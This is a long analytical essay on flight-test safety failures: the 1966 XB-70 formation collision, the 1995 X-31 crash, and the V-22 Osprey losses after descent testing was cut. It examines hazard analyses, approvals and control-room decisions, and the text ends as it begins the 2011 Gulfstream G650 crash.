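Most of these descriptions were partly true, but none would have prompted an official to ask whether five dissimilar aircraft should fly close together for half an hour. Once one official had approved the session, others were also more likely to accept it. Colonel James Smith, the base's head of public affairs, learned of it two days beforehand and raised no objection once he knew that Cate had agreed. John McCollom, the XB-70 programme director, heard the plan at the preflight briefing on 7 June and could have cancelled it, but he said nothing.

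The same briefing covered the test in more detail than the photographs. North American went through the objectives and procedures for the day's test points, including a supersonic run that the team had added only the day before. Fritz then described the formation as a loose V without giving specific distances between the aircraft. Nobody named a formation commander, although Cotton considered himself in charge. White, who would lead the formation in the XB-70, wasn't there, and neither was Skyrud, who was briefed only by telephone.

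Formal hazard reviews were only beginning in 1966, so it would be unfair to expect a modern hazard worksheet. But if the team had planned the formation flight as it planned an ordinary airspeed calibration, it would probably have set a separation distance and put someone in charge.

### Forty-five minutes in formation

White and Cross finished their test points without difficulty. Clouds then forced the formation to move east and climb from the planned 20,000 feet to 25,000, where it flew a shorter circuit than the one in the briefing. Walker was just off the XB-70's right wing, with Fritz outside him. The Learjet's radio could not use the military aircraft's band, so a ground controller relayed messages between its crew and the formation.

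The session was supposed to last 30 minutes. When the time was up, Fritz asked whether the photographers had finished, and Lacy asked for another 15 minutes. The pilots checked that they had enough fuel and stayed, but nobody seems to have asked how tired they were or whether they could still hold their positions safely. Walker had said at one point, "I need another set of hands here, Joe." That was a warning about his workload, although it may have sounded like an ordinary grumble.

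Any of the pilots could have moved away, and White or Cotton could probably have ended the session. But the flight had no agreed commander or finishing time, and leaving early would have spoiled a picture that everyone else was still trying to take, so the photographers in effect decided how long the pilots stayed in formation.

About ten minutes into the extra time, controllers said that a B-58 bomber would pass 5,000 feet above. Several pilots reported seeing its trail, but Walker did not. Then the tail of his F-104 touched the underside of the XB-70's right wingtip. The fighter pitched up, tore through the wingtip, rolled over the top of the bomber and sheared off both its vertical tails. Walker died instantly.

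The XB-70 flew straight and level for 16 seconds. Cotton, watching from the T-38, told the bomber's crew that both vertical tails were gone, then added, "No sweat. Now you're looking good." His damage report showed the value of a chase aircraft, because White and Cross probably couldn't see the damage themselves. The reassurance was a mistake, but an understandable one while the XB-70 was still flying level. When it rolled into an inverted spiral, Cotton and others told the crew to bail out.

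White's arm caught in the doors of his escape capsule, but he ejected and survived with serious injuries. The calls may have helped him, although by then the spiral was already a strong reason to leave. Cross, who NASA says was on his first XB-70 flight, couldn't eject. The mechanism that should have pulled his seat back into its capsule apparently failed, and he died when the aircraft hit the ground.

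### Did the vortex pull Walker in?

A wing produces lift because the air pressure below it is higher than above. At the wingtip, air spills from below the wing to above it and forms a swirling current called a vortex. The XB-70 weighed around 500,000 pounds at full load, so its vortices were powerful. Their force changed sharply over short distances, which would have made it harder for a small aircraft nearby to hold its position.

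The investigators believed that an "inadvertent movement" by Walker's F-104 brought its tail so close to the XB-70 that a collision was imminent. From photographs and other evidence, they found that the wingtip vortex contributed only after that point, when it helped throw the fighter over the bomber. A NASA photo caption, *June 8, 1966*, instead attributes the collision to the F-104 getting caught in the wingtip vortices.

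They also explained that he might not have noticed because he had no good visual reference for judging his distance from the wing. According to the Super Sabre Society, the Air Force's summary report found that Walker could have seen the wing only by looking back uncomfortably over his left shoulder, and that he probably held his position by watching the fuselage ahead. An aircraft drifting sideways at, for example, half a foot per second would move 30 feet in a minute, which is slow enough to miss, especially for a pilot looking up for a B-58.

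The B-58's role is a guess, since nobody can know where Walker was looking. The poor sight line is better established, and it matters more for prevention because someone could have found it before the flight by working out what each pilot would see. The problem remained even though Walker had nearly 5,000 flying hours and had chased the XB-70 before. According to the official analysis in Aviation Week's *August 29, 1966* (1966), every pilot in the formation was qualified in his aircraft.

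### Reprimands and new procedures

In August 1966 Air Force Secretary Harold Brown told the Secretary of Defense that the photo flight would not have happened if Cotton had refused it, if Cate had taken a narrower view of his authority, if Smith had pointed out that it needed higher approval, or if McCollom had used his power to stop it. The Air Force removed Cate from his post and reassigned him. Cotton, Smith and McCollom received written reprimands. Brown thought they had broken the procedures because they did not know them.

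The Air Force began correcting weaknesses in supervision at the test organisation, and Brown promised to update and simplify the regulations. The investigators still wanted test directors to have wide latitude, as long as this did not weaken proper command. The reforms were reasonable, since four people had each failed to use or seek the authority to stop the flight.

However, they mostly concerned who should have approved the flight. Merlin and colleagues think headquarters would almost certainly have refused if anyone had asked. That seems likely, but headquarters might have refused because advertising was a poor use of an expensive aircraft. An official who liked the idea could have approved it without learning that Walker would be unable to see the wingtip. To prevent that, someone has to analyse the formation as well as approve it.

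The loss also left the NASA and Air Force research programme with only the first XB-70, which had poor directional stability above Mach 2.5 and didn't fly again until November.

### Chase as a hazard of its own

An FAA *Risk Assessment Worksheet* for flights into natural icing lists "collision with chase" as a principal risk and rates the test HIGH. The controls are to brief collision avoidance before each flight, establish radio and visual contact before joining up, and fly in formation only in weather suitable for visual flying. Radio and visual contact were both weak in 1966, when the Learjet crew had no direct radio link to the formation and Walker had a poor view of the wing he was flying beside.

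Current Air Force rules cover many of the other gaps. Chase briefings must include minimum safe distances, positions, abort altitudes and radio terms. Show formations need approval from Air Force headquarters. At Eglin, teams must write all chase procedures into the safety plan and the test cards, partly to help crews who didn't plan the test.

During test manoeuvres, a chase aircraft must normally stay at least as far away as route formation, which is looser than close formation, but crews on a briefed photo chase may come closer. This exception is practical, and the U.S. Air Force makes keeping the briefed minimum distance the photo chase pilot's primary responsibility. But the exception relaxes the standard distance for the kind of task that led to the XB-70 collision, so a safety board should ask how the pilot will judge the distance and when the session must end.

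Well-documented collisions involving chase aircraft in formal test programmes seem to be rare. GA Crash Analysis' *Loss of Control in Flight* summarises a looser parallel, a case numbered in the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 series. Two private pilots flew side by side to check an airspeed indicator. After completing the check, they began manoeuvring in what one of them called a "tail chase" and collided. One person died and another was seriously injured. Investigators found that each pilot had failed to keep clear of the other. As with the XB-70, the collision came after the crews had finished the technical work that brought the aircraft together.

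Staying far away makes it harder for a chase crew to spot problems. In the F-22 crash of 2009, the chase aircraft was far enough behind to pose little risk of collision, but its pilot was badly placed to notice that David Cooley's dive was too steep. A board therefore has to decide what the chase crew must see or do on each test point, then choose the greatest distance at which they can do it.

Cameras can do part of a chase aircraft's job. Edwards Air Force Base may require in-flight video so that the control room can see the test aircraft. A camera mounted on the test aircraft can't collide with it, but it shows only what it is pointed at and can't replace a chase crew in watching for traffic or escorting a damaged aircraft home. A chase drone would keep the crew out of danger but could still hit the test aircraft. Crewed chase still seems to be normal for a new type. For the X-59's first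 flight, NASA put a trained photographer in the F/A-18 already flying chase, which avoided adding another aircraft to the formation to take pictures.

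## The X-31 crash of 1995

The X-31 was an experimental fighter that the United States and Germany built to manoeuvre at very high angles of attack, with three paddles in the engine exhaust to help steer it. From 1992, an international team flew the two aircraft from NASA's Dryden center (now Armstrong) at Edwards. On 19 January 1995, ice blocked the first aircraft's airspeed probe. The flight computers acted on the resulting false airspeed, and the aircraft went out of control. Karl-Heinz Lang, a German test pilot who had been with the programme since its early days, ejected and suffered serious back injuries. Merlin's *Lessons of History* puts the aircraft's cost at about $80 million.

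Lang was measuring how the aircraft responded to small control movements, well inside its flight envelope, and the team considered the flight low risk. The danger came from a change the team had made to the aircraft about 20 months earlier and had mostly forgotten.

### A probe without a heater

An aircraft measures its airspeed with a pitot tube, which points forward and catches the oncoming air. The instruments subtract the pressure of the surrounding air from the pressure in the tube, and a larger difference means a higher speed. Ice in the tube spoils the measurement, so most pitot tubes have an electric heater.

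The X-31 originally had a heated probe. After one of the aircraft went out of control during a manoeuvre to 60 degrees angle of attack, the team made several quick modifications in 1993, including a Kiel probe, which has a shroud around its tip and measures more accurately at high angles of attack. Engineers left out the heater because they didn't want to wait for a heated version, according to *Flying Beyond the Stall* (2014), Joyce's history of the programme.

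Omitting the heater was less careless than it sounds, because Edwards is in a desert and the X-31 was not allowed to fly in cloud. Levine's *X-31's loss* reports from a panel of former team members that Brad Neal, the engineer who installed the probe, said the missing heater hadn't seemed unusual to him because NASA's research F-104s also had unheated probes. But the shape of the Kiel probe lowers the pressure of the air passing through it, so ice can form in conditions that would leave an ordinary tube clear. The team learned this only from wind tunnel tests after the crash.

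### How the change got through

The change went through a review on 6 April 1993, when the project team gave Dryden's managers a short technical briefing to get approval to fly with the new probe. The briefing slides didn't mention the heater. The engineer who presented them said later that the people in the room had discussed the heater, but nobody wrote down what they concluded.

The paperwork was also flawed. Merlin and colleagues, who quote the mishap report at length, found that the request for the change didn't mention heating and that the author of a later engineering order assumed the probe had a heater. The final work order correctly included a step to disable the heater's circuit breaker, but no step to mark the cockpit switch as inoperative, so the switch was still labeled "Pitot heat".

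An engineer had also drafted a notice, called a temporary operating procedure, that would have told everyone the probe was unheated. According to the mishap report, the notice was lost before publication, and investigators later found it on its author's computer. According to Levine, however, crew and engineers did receive information about the change, but no system checked whether they had read and understood it. The mishap report is probably the better source on the notice. In either case, nobody had to confirm reading it, and requiring confirmation would also have revealed that it was missing.

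Four of the five active X-31 pilots believed that the heater worked. Accounts differ on what Lang knew. Joyce writes that someone had specifically briefed Lang on the change early on. The crew chief said he had told Lang before the flight that the heater was inoperative, but Lang denied being told. He may have heard it once and forgotten. Technicians also swapped the heated and unheated probes to suit each day's tests, sometimes between flights, so a pilot would have had to remember which probe was on the aircraft.

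The long run of uneventful flights would have made the Kiel probe look safe, but almost all of them were presumably in dry air and gave very little evidence about icing. David Webber, a test conductor who was taking notes in the control room that day, told a 2024 Flight Test Safety Committee workshop that about 300 flights had passed since the modification. That figure must cover both aircraft, because the one that crashed was on only its 292nd flight. Merlin and colleagues count about 150 flights with the probe.

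### The last five minutes

The flight was the third of the day and the last data flight planned for this aircraft. The engineers wanted to fly at 28,000 feet, but forecasters expected cloud below that, so the engineers accepted any altitude above 20,000 feet. Lang took off at 1:46 p.m. and began his test points four minutes later, at between 20,000 and 24,000 feet. He saw an uneven layer of cloud at about 23,000 feet and had no clear horizon.

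The timings below come from Joyce and from a NASA film that the Flight Test Safety Committee replayed at a workshop. The flight lasted 43 minutes, which puts the loss of control at about 2:29 p.m.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 minutes before loss of control | Lang notices moisture and switches on the probe heater |
| About 2½ minutes before | He tells the test conductor, who acknowledges. An engineer says on the control room intercom that the Kiel probe's heater isn't connected |
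| During the next two minutes | Lang reads out 207 knots at an angle of attack of 20 degrees, then starts an automatic test device, which doesn't respond. Fuel runs down to the level for going home, and he begins the landing checks |
| A few seconds before | The conductor tells Lang that the heater "may not be hooked up" |
| Loss of control | A warning tone sounds and the nose pitches up |
| 10 seconds after the tone | Lang ejects, with the nose about 20 degrees past the vertical |

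The airspeed of 207 knots was a clear warning. Rogers Smith, another X-31 pilot, said later that anyone on the programme should have known the aircraft flew at about 135 to 140 knots at that angle of attack. The test device was another clue, because it was designed not to operate above 200 knots.

By the end, the error had reversed, and as the aircraft descended, the indicated speed fell to between 48 and 100 knots while the actual speed was about 170. Air trapped by ice tends to keep its old pressure while the outside pressure rises during descent, so the difference between the two shrinks and the instruments show a lower speed. Merlin and colleagues think the falling number misled Lang into believing that the heater was working.

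### Why a false airspeed made the aircraft diverge

The X-31 was unstable by design, so its computers had to move the control surfaces continually to keep it steady. A control surface has more effect at high speed because the force on it grows roughly with the square of the airspeed. The computers therefore used high gains at low speed and low gains at high speed. The gains set how far the surfaces moved in response to a given error or stick movement.

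At an actual speed of 170 knots, a control surface produces about 2.9 times as much force as at 100 knots (1.7²) and about 12.5 times as much as at 48 knots. If the computers had scaled their gains only to keep the force constant, their corrections would have been between 3 and 12 times too strong. The real gains also depended on altitude and angle of attack and probably had upper limits, so these figures only illustrate how large the overcorrection could have been.

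If the nose is 1 degree too high, a correction of the right size brings it level, but one three times that size moves it down 3 degrees and leaves it 2 degrees too low. The next correction leaves it 4 degrees too high, and the one after that 8 degrees too low. In this simplified model, the swings die out if the corrections are less than twice the right size and grow if they are more than twice. The pilot can't easily stop the swings, because the computers also exaggerate his inputs. Lang pushed the stick fully forward, and the nose kept rising.

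Joyce's account of the fall supports this explanation. As the empty aircraft fell, the ice melted, the probe measured the correct pressure again, and the gains returned towards their proper values. NASA's tracking cameras recorded the aircraft steadying before it hit the desert within a quarter mile of an occupied house.

### The backup mode and the hazard analysis

Lang had a button that would probably have saved the aircraft. It selected a backup mode called R3, in which the computers did not use the air data and relied on fixed gains. The fixed gains worked at any speed from 450 knots down to landing, and earlier in the programme pilots had landed uneventfully in R3 after air data computers failed.

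But the computers prompted the pilot to select R3 only when they detected a fault, and they detected bad air data only if two air data computers disagreed. Both air data computers took their pressure from the same probe, so they gave the same wrong airspeed. John Bosworth, NASA's chief engineer for the X-31, described the air data as redundant electronically but not mechanically.

Lang could still have selected R3 without a prompt at any time before the aircraft went out of control. According to Webber, the flight manual had no procedure for doing so, and the team didn't practise it outside specific tests. Pilots normally discussed a change of mode with the control room first. On the earlier X-29, which also had backup modes, pilots often flew in them routinely. Lang might have reached for the button sooner if the X-31 team had done the same.

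The original hazard analysis explains why nobody had written a procedure. In 1989, the contractor, Rockwell, considered the loss of the airspeed signal and listed a plugged tube as a possible cause. Rockwell rated the result critical rather than catastrophic because it expected the system to switch to a backup mode and the aircraft merely to handle less well. A 1992 NASA study listed the hazard as an accepted risk and stated that the air data computers could be relied on to detect bad data. Investigators later searched for code that would do this and found none.

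Before the X-31's first flight, engineers fed false pressures into a simulator connected to real flight hardware, and the simulated aircraft pitched out of control. They didn't file a problem report, thinking that only something sudden, such as a bird striking the probe, could cause the failure, and that the pilot would have time to select R3. Nobody checked this with Dryden's flight operations staff. According to Joyce, Lang had seen the loss of control in the simulator.

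The engineers had dismissed icing because the aircraft had a heated probe and would stay out of cloud. Removing the heater in 1993 took away the first reason, but nobody reopened the analysis. This seems to me the most important failure. The managers at the April briefing were considering a better airspeed probe, and they could hardly have known that an old judgment about the risk of losing the aircraft depended on the heater. They might have noticed if the hazard analysis had listed its assumptions and someone had checked every change against that list.

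### Who could have stopped it

The X-31 team had more than two minutes in which several people could have helped, whereas the control room in the F-22 crash of 2009 had only seconds.

The engineer who knew about the heater told the control room almost at once. The test conductor was busy with a test point and asked about it only afterwards. Some engineers then pulled their headsets aside to talk to each other, so the rest of the room couldn't hear them. Webber, who was sitting between the engineer and the conductor, recalled that the conductor was fairly new to the project but older than Webber, and needed convincing before he would pass on information that seemed incorrect to him. It would have been quicker to tell Lang that there was some doubt about the heater and then settle the question.

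Bosworth had so much static on his line that he couldn't make out Lang's remark about the heater. He said later that he should have called for everyone to stand by while they worked out what was going on. Patrick Stoliker, the lead controls engineer, said that people in the control room had noticed the odd airspeed but hadn't told the whole room or understood what it meant.

Dana Purifoy, the chase pilot, could have compared Lang's airspeed with his own. But Lang was speaking to the control room over an open microphone, and the team had stopped relaying it to the chase aircraft because the relay filled Purifoy's headset with static. Purifoy first learned of the problem when he saw the X-31 pitch up. Lang could also have checked a standby airspeed indicator near his right knee, which had its own pitot tube, but he didn't look at it.

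Several circumstances help explain why they all carried on. The flight was undemanding, the work was nearly finished, and the team was on its seventh flight in two days. Many of the most experienced people had moved to another programme. The contractor's flight control specialists had normally sat in the control room during the earlier envelope expansion, and one of them might have recognised what a false airspeed would do. The mission rules prohibited flying in cloud or precipitation but did not mention icing separately, although Webber lists failing to avoid visible moisture among the day's mistakes.

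The team needed to stop the test early enough to understand the problem and select R3 before Lang descended. Stopping alone would not have been enough, because he had already finished testing and was on his way home when the aircraft went out of control, and the airspeed error was becoming more dangerous as he descended.

### What the board found and what changed

NASA's mishap board drafted its report in March 1995 and released it on 7 November, after a long review by American and German officials, according to Aviation Week's *NASA Mishap*. The board blamed the slow build-up of ice, the false pressure and the wrong gains. It also cited hazard analyses that had missed the danger and the failure to act on simulator results. It listed the unheated probe, the probe's tendency to ice up and the failure to tell people about the heater as contributing causes.

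The board did not fault Lang for not realising that the heater was off, and it concluded that the control room's actions did not cause the crash. Some members of the test team thought this was too lenient and felt the team should have stopped as soon as the airspeed made no sense. Joyce quotes one as saying that "70 kt errors and icing conditions are not acceptable for good flight tests".

I think the critics are right about the control room. People there didn't need to understand gains to see that 207 knots was wrong, and the board wrote that their failure to call a pause didn't match the philosophy the team claimed to follow. But the board had good reason to emphasise the analysis, because a team that believed the computers would catch bad air data had little reason to treat an odd reading as an emergency.

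The board recommended redoing the safety analyses with a focus on single failures that could destroy the aircraft, checking every cockpit switch and label, and controlling temporary procedures properly. It also recommended training everyone on the programme in the basics of system safety. Lang had been hurt on landing, so the board asked for a parachute with a slower descent.

The team modified the second X-31 in less than three months. It fitted a heated Kiel probe, repaired the relay to the chase aircraft and moved the standby airspeed display into the pilot's normal line of sight. It also added software to monitor the air data and prompt the pilot to use a backup mode if the data looked wrong. Pilots could now select a backup mode without consulting the control room, partly because the aircraft would fly at the Paris Air Show without a control room. The aircraft flew again on 13 April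 1995 and performed in Paris that June. It still had limited redundancy in its pressure sensing, so its safety depended on the new software detecting a bad reading.

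## The V-22 Osprey losses and the cut in descent testing

The V-22 Osprey is a tiltrotor, an aircraft with a large rotor on each wingtip. The rotors point upwards for takeoff and landing, like a helicopter's, and tilt forward to act as propellers in cruising flight. Bell and Boeing developed it for the Marine Corps, the Air Force and the Navy. On 8 April 2000, an Osprey rolled over and crashed while landing at Marana, Arizona, during an operational evaluation, killing all 19 Marines aboard. To save time and money, the Osprey's managers had cut most of the test flights planned to explore steep, slow descents, whereas the X-31 team had seen its aircraft's failure in a simulator and misjudged it.

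### A rotor descending into its own wake

A rotor holds an aircraft up by pushing air down. If the aircraft descends quickly with little forward speed, air also flows up towards the rotor from below. Once the upward flow approaches the speed of the downwash, air starts circulating around the edge of the rotor instead of passing through it. In this condition, called vortex ring state, the rotor loses lift, and adding power, the natural reaction to sinking too fast, makes the loss worse. The pilot has to gain forward speed and fly out of the disturbed air.

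A standard formula gives the downwash speed at the rotor in a hover as √(T/2ρA), where T is thrust, ρ is air density and A is the area the rotors sweep. For an Osprey weighing 45,000 pounds, with two 38-foot rotors, this is about 65 feet per second, or 3,900 feet per minute. Vortex ring state can begin at a descent rate well below this speed. The Osprey's rotors are small for its weight, so its downwash is fast, and in theory it can descend faster than a similar helicopter before entering vortex ring state.

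The consequences are worse in an Osprey, though. A conventional helicopter in vortex ring state usually sinks more or less upright and may hit the ground hard. On an Osprey, one rotor can lose lift while the other keeps it, which rolls the aircraft towards the failing side. A turn can set this off, according to the Panel to Review the V-22 Program, four outsiders whom the Secretary of Defense appointed in December 2000. To turn the nose at low speed, the controls tilt one rotor back and the other forward, and the rotor on the inside of the turn may enter vortex ring state first. Attempts by the pilot or the automatic stabilisation to stop the roll can make it worse, presumably because the correction requires more thrust from the rotor that has lost its lift.

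### Two lost prototypes and a hazard record

The programme had already lost two prototypes, neither of them to vortex ring state. In June 1991 one crashed on its first flight because two of its three roll-rate sensors were miswired. Having three sensors normally protects against one bad reading, but here the majority were bad. The crew survived.

In July 1992 another prototype fell into the Potomac River near Quantico, Virginia, killing all seven people aboard. The aircraft was on a ferry flight and hit the water descending at 6,300 feet per minute, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Oil had leaked from a gearbox, collected in the engine's air inlet and poured into the engine when it tilted upwards, starting a fire that destroyed the shaft that should have let the other engine drive both rotors. The Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which buys the Navy's aircraft and clears them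 to fly, later added drains and fire protection.

Safety engineers did consider vortex ring state in a 1995 record on loss of rotor thrust, which they rated 1D, meaning potentially catastrophic but remote. They did not mention a roll, and they listed "Training" as the control. Training comes last in the Air Force's order of preference for precautions, and it works only if the instructors know what to teach. The rating did little to draw attention to the hazard, since by January 2001 the programme had closed 80 records with the same rating.

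### From 103 test conditions to 33

Flight testing of the redesigned Osprey began in February 1997 and immediately fell behind schedule because the aircraft needed modifications and unplanned maintenance, and new test requirements kept being added. Two months after testing began, the Pentagon authorised low-rate production, so factories were building Ospreys before flight testing was complete.

Managers restructured the test programme several times to catch up. They ran tests concurrently, lengthened the intervals between maintenance, relied more on simulators and dropped some tests altogether. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a letter from the audit office of the US Congress to the Secretary of Defense, reports that managers cut a group of tests that included the investigation of vortex ring state from 103 conditions to 49. Crews flew 33 of those. The other 16, which they skipped, were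 at 0, 40 and 80 knots with a heavily loaded aircraft.

The 103 conditions covered the Osprey's handling at various speeds, weights and descent rates, so they were not all vortex ring tests. According to the Panel to Review the V-22 Program, test pilots flew only ten points below 40 knots before the crash, seven of them at descent rates above 800 feet per minute. They stayed above 10,000 feet for safety, and the most severe points were descents of 1,700 feet per minute at 8 knots and 1,600 at 40 knots.

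GAO says descent testing was cut to recover cost and schedule but names no official who agreed to the cut. NAVAIR decided not to explore vortex ring state further, with assurance from the operational test team, whose crews would fly the evaluation, that they could accept a descent limit of 800 feet per minute at 40 knots or less. The team was probably considering whether it could fly its missions within that limit rather than what would happen to a crew that exceeded it by accident.

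GAO found that managers had an incentive to postpone difficult tests, because a failed test could make a weapons programme look less attractive and expose it to funding cuts. The Panel to Review the V-22 Program similarly thought Pentagon testing had become a way to grade programmes for possible cancellation, at the expense of tests that explore a design. The Osprey's managers had particular reason to worry, because the Secretary of Defense had tried to cancel the aircraft in 1989 and only Congress had kept it going.

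### What the Navy's reviewers had in front of them

In an operational evaluation, service crews fly realistic missions within limits that developmental test pilots have established. The Navy's Board of Inspection and Survey first judges whether the aircraft is ready. The board recommended that the Osprey proceed if the Chief of Naval Operations' staff approved a plan to fix its serious deficiencies, 40 of which were open. The programme also requested 21 waivers, including for the aircraft's lack of clearance to fly in icing conditions. NAVAIR then held a flight readiness review to decide whether the tested envelope was adequate for the evaluation and whether the aircraft was safe to hand over.

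The inspection board did notice some gaps in the testing, and was concerned that the contractor's simulator lacked the data to model autorotation, a helicopter's descent without engine power. The readiness review was an obvious place to ask about the missing descent tests, but its members apparently accepted the 800-foot limit as sufficient.

Reviewers can easily miss a deleted test. An Air Force safety board, for example, rates the hazards of the flights a team proposes, so it does not rate a flight the team has removed. Removing a steep descent even makes the test plan safer, because the test pilot no longer has to fly it. The people at risk are then those who later enter that part of the flight envelope by mistake. At Marana, that was a crew of four carrying 15 other Marines.

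Technical reviewers are more likely to catch the gap because they judge whether a plan will produce the knowledge the programme needs. But they have to see the shortened plan, and being able to reject it matters more than being able to comment on it. No outside reviewer seems to have been able to make the Osprey programme restore its descent tests. A partial remedy would be to give the official who approves the next phase a list of every deleted test and what each would have shown.

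### The approach to Marana

Two Ospreys were to land together at the airport at night. *Dispelling the Myth of the MV-22* reports that the leading aircraft was almost 2,000 feet too high when it reached the point for converting to helicopter flight. The aviation journalist Warwick reported that its co-pilot, who was supposed to say when to start down, had spent 25 seconds looking for something he had dropped. The pilot could have gone around for another attempt, but he descended rapidly, and the second Osprey followed.

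The lead pilot began tilting his rotors upwards at the maximum rate without a signal. The second crew started 11 seconds later, with a tailwind that neither crew knew about. Their aircraft briefly climbed, then descended at more than 3,900 feet per minute and moved too far forward alongside the leader. Its pilot was easing back into position, banking right with some right rudder, when one rotor apparently entered vortex ring state. The Osprey was about 300 feet up and descending at more than 2,000 feet per minute, with a reported airspeed between 30 and 40 knots. It rolled to the right and hit the ground upside down.

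The Marine Corps investigators attributed the crash mainly to the high descent rate at low speed, and found that poor coordination by the lead crew contributed. The second crew was descending at more than two and a half times the rate in the flight manual, and either crew could have broken off the approach.

But the manual gave them little idea of the danger. It contained nothing on vortex ring state, and the 800-foot warning appeared under an emergency procedure called "settling with power". The Navy and Marine Corps use that term for sinking because the engines can't supply enough power, and they call vortex ring state "power settling". The Army and Air Force use the two terms the other way round, and both the analyst behind the 1995 hazard record and the engineer who wrote the warning had learned to fly in the Army. NAVAIR's flight clearance for the evaluation didn't mention the hazard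 either.

The programme had relied on training to control the hazard, then left the explanation pilots needed out of the manual. Three of the four pilots had flown mainly the CH-53, a helicopter whose manual set no specific limit for this kind of descent. The fourth, who commanded the aircraft that crashed, had flown transport aeroplanes and had just over 50 hours in helicopters before joining the programme. The Panel to Review the V-22 Program agreed that the crews broke the limit but doubted that they clearly understood the threat. The panel's view seems fairer than treating the crash as simple indiscipline.

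On at least two occasions during the evaluation, pilots flying in formation had experienced large rolls they hadn't commanded, and nobody filed a hazard report. The rolls probably came from flying through the lead aircraft's wake, which is a different problem from vortex ring state. Developmental crews had flown only four formation flights, totalling 11.7 hours, so the Marana investigators couldn't completely rule out wake turbulence as a contributor to the crash.

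FlightGlobal reported that the Marine Corps planned to keep to its October date for a decision on full-rate production. That decision slipped to December. On 11 December, a hydraulic leak and a software fault brought down another Osprey in North Carolina, killing four Marines, and the Marine Corps asked for a delay.

### Entering vortex ring state on purpose

After Marana, NAVAIR ordered the investigation it had earlier decided against. Test pilots completed 57 data events before the December crash grounded the fleet. They entered full vortex ring state seven times, always below 40 knots and at descent rates between 2,600 and 3,900 feet per minute. They felt some fluctuation in thrust beforehand, but had less natural warning than in most helicopters.

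In late 2001, a NASA panel urged a return to flight testing "without delay" and recommended a new rate-of-descent display, according to AIN's *NASA panel recommends a return to V-22 flight test*. The Osprey flew again on 29 May 2002. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, described the new programme as event-based, meaning that each block of tests began only after crews had finished the earlier tests it depended on. Steep descents were the first tests after checks of the flight control software.

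Carroll's *V-22 Starts High Rate of Descent Testing* describes the start of the main series that November, when the team flew 13 test points in two flights with a specially instrumented aircraft. The first phase checked the existing descent limit of 800 feet per minute at 40 knots. In the second, pilots would gradually descend faster and fly slower until they reached vortex ring state. Lewis reported that one crew entered it at 2,000 feet per minute and 16 knots, then recovered by tilting the rotors forward. A helicopter pilot can't do this, and it lets the Osprey recover quickly if there is enough height.

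NAVAIR had meanwhile rewritten the manual to explain vortex ring state, tell pilots to minimise turning and rolling inputs during steep descents, and list a descent rate of 800 feet per minute among the operating limits. For a time the manual tied this limit to a rotor angle of 80 degrees instead of an airspeed of 40 knots. Some pilots thought this too restrictive, but it avoided relying on airspeed indicators that are inaccurate at low speed.

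A cockpit warning was harder to agree on. In July 2000, Lieutenant General Fred McCorkle, the head of Marine aviation, thought it would be "very hard to do" (Garamone, 2000). The Osprey eventually got a sink-rate warning. In September 2005, DOT&E judged the testing adequate and the aircraft effective and suitable, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production that month, according to DOT&E's *V-22 Osprey Joint Advanced Vertical Lift Aircraft*.

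### Was 800 feet per minute a safe limit?

The programme's defenders had a good argument about the number itself:

| Condition | Descent rate (feet per minute) | Airspeed (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the manual | 800 | 40 or less |
| Most severe points flown before the crash | 1,700 and 1,600 | 8 and 40 |
| Marana aircraft as it lost control | More than 2,000 | About 30 to 40 |
| Entry reported in later tests | 2,000 | 16 |
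| Seven full entries in tests during 2000 | 2,600 to 3,900 | Below 40 |

An Osprey apparently had to descend at least two and a half times as fast as the limit allowed before it entered vortex ring state. Peretz Friedmann, an aerospace engineer at the University of Michigan, said in a 2001 article that the answer was simply not to descend at that speed. The operational testers found that the limit didn't interfere with their missions.

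Critics replied that a crew could use up this margin quickly. In a simulator, pulling the thrust lever fully back took the Osprey from level flight at 40 knots to a descent of more than 3,000 feet per minute within three seconds. If the rate builds steadily, it rises from 800 to 2,600 feet per minute in less than two seconds, and the pilot may take much of that time to react. GAO also quotes a November 2000 warning from DOT&E that the first sign of trouble might be an uncontrollable roll. DOT&E pointed out that crews were most likely to exceed the limit at night, under fire or after a malfunction, and worried that obeying it might restrict them in combat.

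Spinney (2001) and the retired admiral John Shanahan argued more broadly in *Buy Before You Fly & the Politics of Risk Reduction (II)* that the Pentagon starts production early to spread jobs across congressional districts, which makes a programme hard to cancel whatever the test results. Their argument fits the pressure on the Osprey programme, but they offer no direct evidence that it explains the cut in descent testing.

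The later tests largely support the limit but not the decision to stop exploring beyond it. Even flying all 103 conditions might not have revealed the roll. The pilots might have had to descend faster than 2,000 feet per minute to find it, and GAO doesn't give the descent rates for those conditions. A proper build-up that continued until the pilots found the boundary would have had a much better chance of revealing it. DOT&E acknowledged that the officials who set the limits for the evaluation knew the Osprey might enter vortex ring state but didn't expect the roll that followed. Pilots are likely to respect a limit more if they know that exceeding it can turn the aircraft upside down.

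### Known risks that remain open

Four Osprey crashes killed 20 service members between 2022 and the end of 2025. The main mechanical problems involved the clutch and gearbox, not vortex ring state, but official reviews again found that the programme had left known risks unresolved. Moldafsky (2026), in *Osprey Aircraft*, told Congress that 34 of the 79 risk assessments since 2010 were still open or under monitoring in June 2025. Six were general aviation risks that the programme had accepted, and the other 28 had a median age of about nine years.

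NAVAIR (2025) maintains that the Osprey is airworthy under established controls, and its review made 32 recommendations. The review found 12 unresolved risks in the 1D category, the rating engineers gave vortex ring state in 1995. According to The Air Current, six of those risks had already occurred in flight, in 74 events, three of which were catastrophic.

*New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (Defense One, 2025) reports NAVAIR's finding that earlier reviews in 2001, 2009 and 2017 had no way to track whether anyone carried out their recommendations. The Pentagon accepted all five recommendations in GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025), including one for clear responsibility and periodic reviews of known risks, but all five were still open in July 2026.

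## The Gulfstream G650 crash of 2011

On 2 April 2011 a Gulfstream G650, a long-range business jet, crashed during a test takeoff at Roswell, New Mexico, with one engine deliberately set to idle. Both pilots and both flight test engineers aboard died. Twice in the previous five months, a G650 had rolled unexpectedly just after leaving the ground. Gulfstream therefore already had the data it needed to identify the problem, unlike the Osprey's managers, who had cancelled flights that might have revealed theirs. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), explains what the company could have learned from those two rolls and why it didn't.

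### A takeoff speed the aircraft couldn't meet

Takeoff safety speed, or V2, is the speed an aircraft should reach by the time it is 35 feet up if one engine has failed. It gives the pilot a margin above the stall and enough control to keep climbing. A lower V2 shortens the takeoff. Gulfstream had guaranteed that the G650 could take off within 6,000 feet, give or take 8%, so it wanted the lowest possible V2.

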